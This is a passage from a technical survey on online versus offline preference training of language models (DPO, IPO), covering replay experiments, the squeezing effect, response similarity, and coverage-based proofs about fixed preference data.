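On most of the datasets, training on the shuffled data worked little better than training on the original offline pairs, even though the shuffled data included every response and label from the online run. The exception was Chatbot Arena, where the results were much closer to those of online training.

When Tang and colleagues varied how much they shuffled the order of the data, performance stayed about the same at low levels and dropped only after substantial shuffling. They suggest that lightly shuffled data are still nearly on-policy. Noukhovitch and colleagues, who copied the golden-model design, found something similar with online DPO. Training on samples from one update earlier matched fully synchronous training at all three model sizes they tried and took 25% less time at the largest.

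However, shuffling both breaks the match between each pair and the weights that train on it and changes which pairs come last. An online run ends on responses from its most developed policies, while a shuffled run ends on a mixture that includes weak responses from early policies. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that learning from weak responses late in training could be counterproductive, so they tested response quality separately.

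### Pairs from a much better policy

If offline training does worse because its responses are weak, replacing them with strong ones should improve it. Tang and colleagues took the final online policies, which had very high win rates, sampled two new responses per prompt and had the golden model label the pairs. They then trained offline on these pairs for 20,000 steps with several learning rates, but the resulting policies were only slightly better than the SFT model.

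The researchers present this as a case that existing theory fails to predict. In theory, the optimal IPO policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{sft}}(y\mid x)\,e^{p(y\succ\mu\mid x)/\beta},$$

where $\mu$ is the policy that wrote the data and $p(y\succ\mu\mid x)$ is the chance that response $y$ beats one of its responses. They read this as a promise to improve on $\mu$. Strictly, the formula guarantees only that $\pi^*$ does at least as well against $\mu$ as the SFT model does, which is a much lower bar when $\mu$ is far stronger. The small size of the improvement is still surprising. Their explanation is that the theory assumes $\mu$ gives some probability to every possible response, whereas real samples from a trained policy cover only a small part of the space.

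Another, simpler reason may be that a contrastive loss raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, so whatever the two responses have in common tends to cancel out. If both summaries are concise and accurate, the pair carries little information about why those qualities are good. The experiment is strong evidence that pairs of excellent responses make poor training data for a much weaker model under IPO, but it does not show that the responses themselves contain nothing worth learning.

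### Better classifiers that write worse responses

A policy trained with DPO or IPO can also classify preference pairs, with the response that has the higher implicit reward as the predicted winner. Perhaps online training works better because the proxy is a more accurate classifier than the offline policy.

The proxy reached about 70% to 90% accuracy on its training data, while offline policies of the same size peaked at about 70%. It was also better at classifying pairs generated during an online run, although its accuracy fell as the policy moved away from the original data, which helps explain why online training eventually over-optimizes. The comparison was not quite even, because the proxy takes both responses as input together, while a policy scores each one separately.

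Swamy and colleagues removed this difference by using reward models that score one response at a time. When all models started from the same checkpoint and used the same data, an ordinary reward model classified held-out pairs more accurately than a policy trained as a classifier without a reference model, and that policy was more accurate than one trained with DPO. The ranking was the same when they used each model to select the best of many new samples. This is good evidence that a separate reward model learns more from the labels than a policy does.

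A policy that classifies better does not necessarily write better. Among the offline policies trained by Tang and colleagues, classification accuracy had little correlation with win rate. Online policies wrote better responses than offline policies but classified the original pairs less accurately, scoring slightly below the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 60% to 70% for offline policies. No policy did significantly better than chance at classifying pairs of its own samples. An optimal policy would classify them perfectly if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, so all of these policies were probably far from optimal.

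Tang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the way the training data keeps changing in online training. Once the policy learns to separate the responses in one batch, it starts generating different ones, so it never has time to learn any fixed set of pairs thoroughly. Meanwhile, its probability keeps shifting towards better responses. In offline training, the policy can learn the fixed pairs thoroughly, but training affects new responses only indirectly. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) describes how an update can lower the DPO loss by ranking two responses in the dataset more accurately, while also moving probability to worse responses outside the dataset.

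*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) tracked classification accuracy and win rate while a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model went through DPO training on Anthropic's dialogue data. A pair counted as correct if the model gave the chosen response the higher probability, without adjusting for the reference model. Early in training, accuracy and win rate rose together. Once the weights had moved far enough from the reference model, accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still improving. Pooling checkpoints from both phases could produce the weak correlation that Tang and colleagues saw. Their finding therefore applies to training as a whole, and classification accuracy may still be a useful signal near the start.

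### Fine-tuning on winners and using larger policies

The winning responses in the dataset became less likely during training in all of Tang and colleagues' runs, most strongly in the offline ones. To test whether the contrastive loss caused the online advantage, they replaced IPO with best-of-2, which fine-tunes only on the winner of each pair.

With the best-of-2 loss, online training kept its lead on two datasets, so the contrastive loss cannot be the whole explanation. On Chatbot Arena, offline training did about as well, and slightly better at high KL divergence. Unlike in the IPO replay test, training on shuffled online data roughly matched online training, so the order of the responses mattered little. The coverage hypothesis therefore failed under IPO partly because of the loss itself.

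This looks inconsistent with the results of Noukhovitch and colleagues, whose best-of-2 baseline did badly on stale samples. An important difference is that stale samples always come from earlier policies, whereas a shuffled archive includes responses from later, better policies from the first step.

Tang and colleagues also trained policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, keeping the 770-million-parameter proxy. For each size and method, they used the 90th percentile of the results as the best achievable performance and divided it by the online figure. On two of three datasets, the larger policies closed much of the gap between shuffled and online data. The gap between ordinary offline data and online data shrank more slowly, and the researchers could not tell whether it would eventually close. The trend on Chatbot Arena was unclear.

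These runs differed in training as well as size. To save compute, the researchers used smaller batches and fewer steps for the larger policies, and the 11-billion-parameter model was trained on only about half of the SFT data, while the smallest was trained on all of it three or four times. Still, the trend agrees with Noukhovitch and colleagues' finding that larger policies tolerate stale samples better. If it continues up to the model sizes that laboratories train today, the order of the data would matter less for those models and the choice of responses would matter more.

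### Pairs from different checkpoints

Tang and colleagues rejected most of their explanations, then looked for a property of offline data that improved the result. They built pairs from three stages of an online run (the SFT model, step 800 and step 4,000) and had the golden model label every pair. The table compares these datasets with the original one.

| Source of the two responses | Close to the SFT model? | Contrast between the two | Offline result |
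|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | Both | Small | Among the two best |
| SFT model and step 800 | One | Large | Among the two best |
| Step 800 and step 4,000 | Neither | Large | No better than two responses from step 4,000 |
| Step 4,000 twice | Neither | Small | Slightly better than the SFT model |

A large contrast between the two responses did not help when both came from later policies, and high quality did not help either. The two datasets with at least one response close to the SFT model did best, and the better of the two depended on the task. Tang and colleagues conclude that closeness to the starting model matters most, because it lets offline training make at least one solid improvement, much like the first stage of an online run.

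The original pairs count as close to the policy because the SFT model was trained on them. Tang and colleagues had no separate data for supervised fine-tuning, so they pooled all four preference datasets and fine-tuned on both the winning and the losing responses. They treat each original pair as roughly equivalent to two samples from the SFT model. The pairs are off-policy because people or other models wrote them, but they are much closer to the policy than GPT-4's answers would be to a small model that had never trained on them. The paper's main comparison therefore reflects the difference between the starting policy and the current one more than the effect of using another model's responses. The online advantage could be larger when the offline pairs come from a very different model.

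The checkpoint experiment also did not include a dataset pairing the SFT model with step 4,000, which would have kept one response close while increasing both contrast and quality. Without it, the evidence for closeness depends mainly on the difference between the second and third rows, and those rows also differ in what the model can learn from the pairs. Pairs from the SFT model and step 800 contrast what the model currently writes with something better, whereas pairs from steps 800 and 4,000 contrast two kinds of text that the model seldom writes.

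Swamy and colleagues provide a cleaner test of closeness. They sampled all the training pairs from the SFT model, had GPT-4o label them, and ran offline DPO. Resampling from the SFT model and labelling with a learned reward model then gave no real advantage, whereas they had found a gap of 10 to 12 points with human-labelled pairs from a variety of models. A second round, with pairs sampled from the model that offline DPO had produced, did improve the win rate. Both results support Tang and colleagues, since pairs from the starting model help at first and training then benefits from newer samples.

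### Whether fresh sampling is the cause

Tang and colleagues conclude that on-policy learning is fundamentally necessary for alignment, but add that offline algorithms can avoid the problem if trainers keep refreshing the data. Swamy and colleagues object that this conclusion comes from eliminating alternatives and doesn't explain why applying the proxy's labels to the policy's own samples should help if those labels contain no new information.

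To test whether the extra samples make optimisation easier, the DeepMind team nearly tripled the number of prompts used for online training. The win rate barely changed. Their own explanation is that judging responses is easier to learn than writing them. If that is right, fresh samples should not help on tasks where judging is little or no easier than writing, so they tried two such tasks. One was to write two-word summaries, which makes writing almost as simple as judging. Sampling from the offline DPO policy and training again raised the win rate by about 1 point at most. In the other task, the reward was the word overlap with a human reference summary, so an accurate judge would have to know the reference and could just as easily write it. The extra round of training gave no improvement.

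These are the most informative results against a general benefit of fresh samples, because the gain disappeared even though the samples were as on-policy as before. Coverage could still explain the result on the two-word task, since there are far fewer plausible two-word summaries than full-length ones and a fixed dataset can include a larger share of them.

Other researchers have tried to get the benefits of online training from fixed data by changing the loss. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) attributes over-optimization to the mismatch between the fixed data and the trained policy's own responses. It reweights the fixed pairs so that the loss approximates an on-policy one. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) argue that the division between online and offline is incidental. Their modified losses select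 training data in a way that imitates how people perceive probability. With offline, off-policy data, these losses matched their online counterparts on tasks with and without checkable answers, and training ran up to six times faster. If that result holds widely, the gap Tang and colleagues found is a weakness of standard losses on fixed data, and fresh sampling is one way to fix it.

### Replay tests on newer models

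The T5X policies were small and dated even in 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the shuffled replay with preference pairs on a recent chat model. The closest test is by Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*. They saved all the responses from a 1,000-step reinforcement learning run that trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems, with a program marking each answer right or wrong.

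Replaying the original updates failed, even in the original order. Accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose at first, then fell to nearly zero by step 100. Sheng and colleagues attribute the collapse to the baseline that the algorithm subtracts from each reward. Once the replayed model differs slightly from the one that generated the responses, the baseline term makes the two diverge further. Tang and colleagues saw no such collapse in their ordered replay, which they credit partly to IPO's regularization towards the SFT model.

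Sheng and colleagues then discarded the rewards and fine-tuned the base model on every saved response, including the wrong answers, with one update per batch. When trained on the responses in chronological order, the model closely followed the online learning curve, with an average gap between 0.2 and 1.1 percentage points on four benchmarks. It fell short of the online result when the responses were shuffled. When the order was reversed, its MATH-500 accuracy rose from about 57% to 70% within 100 updates, while it was training on the latest responses, then fell back to about 57% as it reached the earliest ones.

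The order of the data also mattered on a modern model, but the reversed run suggests a different reason than Tang and colleagues proposed. Those late responses came from a policy that had trained for hundreds of steps, so they were far from on-policy for the base model, yet it learned from them quickly. Repeated training on the final batch alone brought the Qwen model to within 1 percentage point of the online result on three benchmarks. A much smaller model, SmolLM2-360M, needed the last 50 batches to get that close. A model trained by this kind of imitation ends up resembling the data it trained on last, whether or not that data was on-policy.

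Training on pairs from the final policy with the IPO loss had barely improved the SFT model. The two experiments used different models, tasks, labels and losses, so comparing them cannot show how much of that failure comes from the contrast between responses. Replaying preference pairs in reverse order, or fine-tuning on the winning responses from step 4,000, would test this.

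## What a DPO update does to responses the model rarely writes

Tang and colleagues found that pairs of excellent responses from a much better policy barely improved a weaker model. One possible reason is that the DPO gradient pushes a rejected response down just as hard when the model would almost never have written it, and the probability this frees can go to responses other than the chosen one.

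### The gradient of a single pair

Let $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ be the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, and let $u=\hat r_w-\hat r_l$, so the loss is $-\log\sigma(u)$. Its derivative with respect to $u$ is $-\sigma(-u)$. The reference model is frozen, so only the trained model's log-probabilities contribute to the gradient of $u$, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

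A training step moves against this gradient, so it pushes the chosen response's log-probability up and the rejected one's down with equal weight. Apart from $\beta$, that weight depends only on the gap between the two implicit rewards, not on how likely either response is. At the first update it is $\beta/2$ for every pair, whether the rejected response has a log-probability of −40 or −400 under the model. The weight also shrinks slowly as the gap grows. With $\beta=0.1$, the sigmoid factor drops to 1% only after the chosen response's odds against the rejected one have risen about $10^{20}$-fold.

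REINFORCE uses the same $\nabla\log\pi$ terms as DPO but averages them over the model's own samples, so each response's term carries an expected factor of $\pi(y\mid x)$. A bad response with probability 0.01 contributes to the update in about one sample out of a hundred. Strictly on-policy DPO gets a similar factor from sampling. Off-policy pairs lack this factor unless the trainer reweights them by their probability.

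### Four responses and one rejection

Suppose a model has only four possible responses, each with a logit, the raw score that the softmax function converts into a probability. For a response $l$ with probability $p_l$, the gradient of $\log p_l$ is $1-p_l$ with respect to the logit of $l$ and $-p_i$ with respect to the logit of any other response $i$. A unit gradient step that lowers $\log p_l$ therefore lowers the logit of $l$ by $1-p_l$ and raises the logit of each other response $i$ by $p_i$.

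| Response | Start | After rejecting D | After rejecting A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.683 | 0.439 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.253 | 0.442 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.062 | 0.108 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

Rejecting D lowers its probability by less than 0.01, but A's probability rises by 0.08, nearly all of it from B and C. Rejecting A lowers its probability by 0.16 and raises the probability of every other response.

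The same thing happens with small steps. A response $i$ other than the rejected one gains probability only if

$$p_i+p_l>\sum_j p_j^2.$$

The right-hand side is the chance that two samples from the model are identical, which is high when the model puts most of its probability on a few responses. Here it is 0.458. Only A passes this test when D is the rejected response, but all the other responses pass when A is rejected.

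### What the example leaves out

The example includes only the part of the gradient that lowers the rejected response. If C is the chosen response and D the rejected one, the term that raises C lowers the other logits by exactly as much as the term that lowers D raises them. The full update therefore adds 1 to C's logit and subtracts 1 from D's. C's probability then rises from 0.09 to 0.21, while the probability of A, the most likely response, falls to 0.52.

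This cancellation works only if both pushes act on the same logits. A language model computes new logits at every position from the text so far, and that text is no longer the same for two responses after the first token where they differ. From there on, the update pushes down the rejected response's tokens with no direct upward push to offset it. The example therefore describes the choice of a single next token after that point better than the choice of a whole response. On-policy responses also contain some unlikely tokens, but usually fewer than off-policy responses do.

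Real logits also depend on shared parameters, so an update to one response changes others. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) measured this for pairs written by GPT-4o. One gradient step on a single pair raised the probability of the chosen response and of responses similar in meaning to it, lowered the probability of the rejected response, and barely affected an unrelated response. Such spillover can raise or lower the chosen response's probability, depending on what else is in the batch.

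### The squeezing effect in language models

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call the shift of probability towards the model's most likely response the squeezing effect. For a softmax classifier with fixed features, they prove that a gradient step against the rejected option always lowers its probability and always raises that of the most likely other option. They report only as a trend that unlikely options lose probability, and that they lose more when the distribution is peaked or the rejected option is already unlikely.

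They illustrated the difference between on-policy and off-policy DPO with a 50-class problem, again applying only the downward push. To represent on-policy DPO, they rejected the most likely class. Its probability moved to three other likely classes, and the rest barely changed. To represent off-policy DPO, they rejected a class with a probability of about $10^{-5}$. This raised the top class's probability and lowered all the others, including those three.

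The language-model experiments used Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, the experiments tracked the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, ChatGPT's rephrasings of both, and unrelated texts. All of these probabilities fell over long DPO runs. Rejected responses fell faster than their rephrasings, and chosen responses fell more slowly than theirs. The declines were faster with more SFT before DPO, as the theory predicts, because SFT on chosen responses makes the model's output distribution more peaked.

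To find where the missing probability went, Ren and Sutherland recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely next token at every position in each chosen response. The total rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. This is good evidence that the model's next-token distributions became more peaked, which could explain why heavily trained DPO models sometimes repeat phrases. But the most likely tokens at each position do not together form a response the model would write, so the measurement does not show which complete responses gained probability. Eight epochs is also much longer than a typical DPO run.

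Ren and Sutherland did not run on-policy DPO on a language model, because its responses keep changing and are hard to track with a fixed set of probes. In their closest experiment, they kept the same pairs but made the rejected responses more likely before DPO, by fine-tuning a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model on both responses in each pair instead of only the chosen one. They then ran ordinary DPO. The table gives this model's win rate against one that had the usual SFT and the same amount of DPO.

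| Epochs of DPO | Judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo | Judged by Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The other tracked responses also lost probability more slowly, so the result supports squeezing as a cause of poor off-policy training. However, the extra SFT also gave the model more varied data and changed the reference model, and both changes could also have contributed to the result.

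Squeezing also cannot explain all of the online advantage that Tang and colleagues measured. They had already trained their SFT model on both responses in every pair, which is the same remedy, and online training still performed better.

Other work attributes squeezing to the update instead of the source. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, traces it to "easy negatives", rejected responses for which the loss is already small but the downward push remains too large. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes it to errors that grow fastest in directions where the loss curves sharply, and reduces it with a different optimiser. Removing the push altogether would also remove its benefits. Tajwar and colleagues found that the push helped on several tasks, which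 they credit to mode-seeking, and *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that it may help DPO generalise better than SFT.

### Four combinations of sources on mathematics problems

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) compared sources of preference pairs directly. The three Ds are problems the paper attributes to DPO: a drastic drop in the rejected response's likelihood, degradation into merely suppressing rejected responses, and dispersion of probability to responses outside the dataset.

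Their theory starts from the derivatives of the loss with respect to the two probabilities, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\pi_l}{\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\pi_w}=-\frac{\pi_w}{\pi_l}.$$

As $\pi_l$ approaches zero, the derivative with respect to the rejected response's probability grows without limit, and the one for the chosen response vanishes. This imbalance depends on taking the gradient with respect to probabilities. With respect to log-probabilities, the two derivatives are always equal and opposite, as the DPO gradient above shows. Yan and colleagues find in an appendix that the gradients on individual token logits are also similar in size, though they argue that the problems still build up over a whole sequence.

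The first test of the theory used a small network with four prompts and ten responses: four chosen, four rejected and two that never appear in the training pairs. A starting probability of 0.12 represented an on-policy response and 0.02 an off-policy one. When all eight trained responses started at 0.12, the best response reached about 0.6 and little probability moved to the unseen ones. The off-policy version has a built-in disadvantage, because if all eight start at 0.02, the two unseen responses hold the other 0.84 before training begins.

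The main experiment used Baichuan2-33B and prompts from MATH, a dataset of competition problems. For on-policy responses, the model wrote eight answers per problem and GPT-4 picked the best and worst. Filtering left 5,826 pairs. The off-policy chosen responses were the dataset's own solutions, and the off-policy rejected ones came from Qwen1.5-7B, a weaker model. The table shows how the average log-probability per token changed, and how many answers earned full marks from GPT-4 on 2,000 MATH problems and on SuperCLUE-Math, a test set not used in training.

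| Chosen response | Rejected response | Change for chosen | Change for rejected | MATH | SuperCLUE-Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | – | – | 25.7% | 79.5% |
| On-policy | On-policy | −0.003 | −0.004 | 29.9% | 80.2% |
| Dataset | On-policy | +0.158 | −0.073 | 29.2% | 72.2% |
| On-policy | Qwen | +0.002 | −0.313 | 28.2% | 74.8% |
| Dataset | Qwen | +0.057 | −0.078 | 28.6% | 80.2% |

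Yan and colleagues conclude that on-policy pairs work best because their rejected responses lose probability most slowly. Their results only weakly support this explanation. On MATH, sampling error is about one percentage point, so the four DPO results are hard to tell apart. If answers with minor flaws also count as successes, training on fully off-policy pairs gives the highest MATH score, 38.1% against 37.5% for on-policy pairs. On SuperCLUE-Math, the fully on-policy and fully off-policy pairs tied, and the harm came from pairs that mixed the two. The rate of decline does not predict this harm, since the probability of rejected responses fell by almost the same amount in the second and fourth DPO runs, whose scores were 8 points apart.

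In both mixed sets, one response in each pair was far more likely under the starting model than the other. The model could therefore lower the loss by learning to tell who wrote each response rather than which mathematics was correct. This could plausibly explain the poor transfer, but the experiment did not test it.

The differences were clearer for the smaller Baichuan2-13B. Full marks on MATH rose from 6.0% to 7.9% with the pairs labelled on-policy and fell to between 3.2% and 4.8% with the other three sets. But the 33B model wrote those "on-policy" responses, because the 13B model could not write enough good ones. The chosen responses had an average log-probability per token of −0.92 under the 13B model and −0.36 under the 33B model, which contradicts Yan and colleagues' argument that the two models, which share training data, have nearly identical output distributions. The largest benefit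 in the study therefore came from off-policy pairs written by a stronger related model. Those responses were still much more likely under the 13B model than the dataset solutions (−1.68) or the Qwen responses (−1.71), which suggests that how likely a response is under the model being trained matters more than whether that model wrote it.

The researchers also slowed the decline directly by using a smaller $\beta$ for the rejected response. On the 33B model's own pairs, this raised the full-mark rate from 29.9% to 30.1% on MATH and from 80.2% to 81.2% on SuperCLUE-Math. These gains are too small to show that the decline was reducing accuracy much.

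### Why chosen responses lose probability

In the table above, the chosen responses lost probability only when both responses were on-policy, and the same was true for the 13B model. This is the opposite of what squeezing would suggest, but it follows from how the KL divergence works. If responses $y$ are samples from the reference model, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)\le 0.$$

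Any change to the model lowers the average log-probability of responses sampled from the starting checkpoint, provided there are enough of them. So when both responses in each pair come from that checkpoint, the chosen responses can gain log-probability on average only if the rejected ones lose at least as much. This limit does not apply to pairs from other models.

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) links falling implicit rewards to the choice of reference model. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes earlier work that used the KL argument to conclude that DPO inevitably makes chosen responses less likely. That conclusion is too strong for pairs in general, but it fits the common practice of running SFT on the chosen responses first, which makes them resemble samples from the reference model. It would also explain why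 Tang and colleagues saw winning responses lose probability offline as well as online. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found the decline on test pairs as well as training pairs.

Similarity between the two responses is another cause. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Unintentional Unalignment* with one prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01. After five steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average, but by step 25 most of the probability had moved to variants of "no".

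This happens because the model computes each token's logit as the inner product of a hidden vector and a vector for that token. DPO moves the hidden vector along the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never", which raises the logit of every token whose vector points in that direction. Whatever the two vectors have in common cancels out in the difference. In Gemma-2B, the difference had a component of length 0.16 along the vector for "No" and a component of length 3.14 perpendicular to it.

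For longer responses, Razin and colleagues developed a similarity score based on the model's hidden vectors. They ranked UltraFeedback pairs by this score and trained on subsets of 512 pairs. Training on the most similar pairs greatly lowered the probability of the chosen responses, while training on the least similar pairs raised it. Other models wrote these pairs, so similarity matters for off-policy data too.

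A fall in a response's probability is harmless if the responses that become more likely are just as good, such as a different wording of the same answer. To test when it does harm, Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of the model's own responses. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, and DPO cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. The table compares this run with three alternatives.

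| Training | Change in chosen log-probability | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Own pairs | −48.1 | Fell to 33.4% |
| Own pairs plus an SFT term in the loss | +28.6 | No drop |
| The 5% of own pairs with the lowest similarity scores | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |
| Pairs from other models, with human labels | +24.9 | No drop |

In the third run, the probabilities of the chosen responses fell, but the model still ended up refusing more often, so the decline alone is not enough to tell whether training has gone wrong. The first run shows that sampling responses from the model does not prevent harmful shifts. A model that usually refuses will often produce two refusals, and pairs this similar are the ones that cause trouble. The human-labelled pairs avoided the problem, but they differed in who wrote the responses and how they were labelled, and probably in how often they paired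 a refusal with a harmful answer. The filtered run kept the model's own responses and removed the harm, which suggests that the contrast within each pair is the more direct cause.

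## Proofs about coverage and fixed preference data

Ren and Sutherland, like Razin and colleagues, followed gradient steps to see how DPO moves probability to responses outside its training pairs. Theorists have also studied this problem by instead assuming that training fits the preference data well and asking which policies are consistent with that fit. The answer depends on coverage, which is how well the distribution that produced the data includes the responses another policy would give.

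### Global and local coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, proved that offline DPO needs much stronger coverage than reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on the same pairs. They assume that the reference model generated both responses in every pair, so the data in their proofs are on-policy in the loose sense. Their result concerns the disadvantage of keeping the pairs fixed, regardless of which model generated them.

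Coverage here is a limit on the ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. Suppose a policy gives a response with probability 0.2 and the reference model gives it with probability 0.001. The ratio is 200, so a mistake about that response matters 200 times as much for the policy as it does in an average over the training data. Global coverage requires one constant to limit this ratio for every policy, prompt and response:

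$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\mathrm{glo}}\quad\text{for all }\pi.$$

If the policies include one that always writes a certain response, the reference model must write that response with probability at least $1/C_{\mathrm{glo}}$. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, so at least one has a probability of about $10^{-470}$ or less. If the policies include one that always writes that response, $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ must be at least about $10^{470}$.

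Local coverage sets the same kind of limit, but only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference model is at most $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{kl}}$. Its constant, $C_{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{kl}}}$, cannot exceed $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$. It may be far smaller, because policies near the reference model put little probability on most of the strings that model would never generate.

Global coverage is enough to bound how far the DPO policy falls short of the optimum. Song and colleagues show that this shortfall is at most the error in DPO's implicit reward on responses sampled from the DPO policy and the optimal policy. The training pairs limit that error only on average over the reference model's responses, and converting this to an average over the two policies' responses multiplies the bound by $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$. The shortfall is therefore of order $C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$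 is the mean squared error of the implicit reward on the reference model's responses.

### Two policies with the same DPO loss

Song and colleagues use an example with three possible responses to show that DPO also needs global coverage. The reference model generates only two of them. Suppose $\beta=1$ and a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ 80% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of $\ln 4\approx 1.39$.

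| Policy | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimum | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Alternative | 0.724 | 0.181 | 0.095 | Infinite |

The alternative multiplies the optimum's first two probabilities by $e^{-0.1}$ and gives the remaining 0.095 to $y_3$. The implicit rewards of $y_1$ and $y_2$ are 0.47 and −0.92 under the optimum, and 0.37 and −1.02 under the alternative. Both gaps are 1.39, so both policies predict the label probabilities exactly and have the same average loss, 0.500, on pairs of $y_1$ and $y_2$. No pair contains $y_3$, because the reference model never generates it. But the alternative's KL divergence from the reference model includes the term $0.095\log(0.095/0)$, which is infinite, so the objective that DPO is supposed to optimise is minus infinity for the alternative.

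The loss alone would allow much more extreme policies. A policy that writes $y_3$ 95% of the time and splits the rest 4 to 1 between the other two responses also has a loss of 0.500. Song and colleagues rule out these policies by requiring the implicit rewards to match the true rewards in level as well as in their differences. The alternative meets this requirement with a squared error of only 0.01.

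A real language model gives every string some probability, so the divergence would be finite, but the problem remains. A variant in the paper's appendix uses a rare response whose reward the model overestimates. Suppose the reference model writes this response once in 160,000 samples, $\beta=1$, and its implicit reward is 20 too high. The mean squared error over the reference model's responses is 0.0025. Yet $e^{20}$ is about 485 million, so if all the true rewards are equal, the resulting policy writes the rare response more than 99.9% of the time.

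These examples prove that a bad policy can fit the data, but not that DPO training would reach it, as Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) object in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. The three-response case supports their objection. If each response has its own logit, a DPO step on $y_1$ and $y_2$ changes those two logits by equal and opposite amounts and leaves the third unchanged. Training that starts from the reference model would then end at the optimum. A language model shares its parameters across responses, so this guarantee does not apply to it. However, in a simulation with 500 unrelated responses, Song and colleagues saw DPO raise the average probability of responses outside its data, which suggests that the choice of parameters or optimiser also matters.

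Shared parameters can help as well. Song and colleagues gave 100 responses random 16-dimensional features, made the true reward a linear function of them, and drew training pairs from only 50 of the responses, leaving out the best one. DPO and online reinforcement learning both raised the best response's probability while the preferred responses in the data became less likely. The 50 responses covered all 16 feature directions, so the model could infer the reward of a response that was not in the training data. Counting strings, which produced the figure of $10^{470}$, can therefore greatly overstate how much data a model needs.

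### Why a bounded reward model needs less coverage

Reinforcement learning with a learned reward $\hat r$ aims for the policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}e^{\hat r/\beta}/Z$. A response that the reference model never writes keeps a probability of zero, as long as its reward is finite. More generally, if all the model's rewards lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r]}{\beta}-\log Z\le\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\hat r]}{\beta}\le\frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

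The first inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The trained policy therefore stays within a known distance of the reference model, so only the responses of policies within that distance matter. The trained policy's shortfall is of order $C_{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{kl}}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ with $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{kl}}=2R'/\beta$.

The difference between the methods thus comes from the limit on the reward. Song and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning would also fail on their counterexample if the reward model could give $y_3$ an infinite score. They consider a limit realistic because trainers routinely clip or normalise rewards, whereas DPO's implicit reward is the logarithm of a ratio and has no built-in upper limit.

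The limit depends on $\beta$. With $R'=1$ and $\beta=1$, the reward model can raise a response's odds against another by a factor of at most $e^2$, or about 7.4, which would leave the 1-in-160,000 response very rare. At $\beta=0.1$, a common setting, the factor can reach $e^{20}$, the same as in the failure described above. Song and colleagues also point out that the KL divergence can be small even when a probability ratio is enormous. Local coverage always holds with some finite constant, but that constant can be too large for the guarantee to be of much use.

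In the theorem's proof, the reward model learns only from the original pairs. Reinforcement learning generates new samples, but nobody labels them, and they are used only to estimate its objective. A survey, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), explains the theorem by saying that online methods generate their own data and so discover good responses that the dataset lacks, but the proof does not use this kind of exploration.

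### An offline loss that needs less coverage

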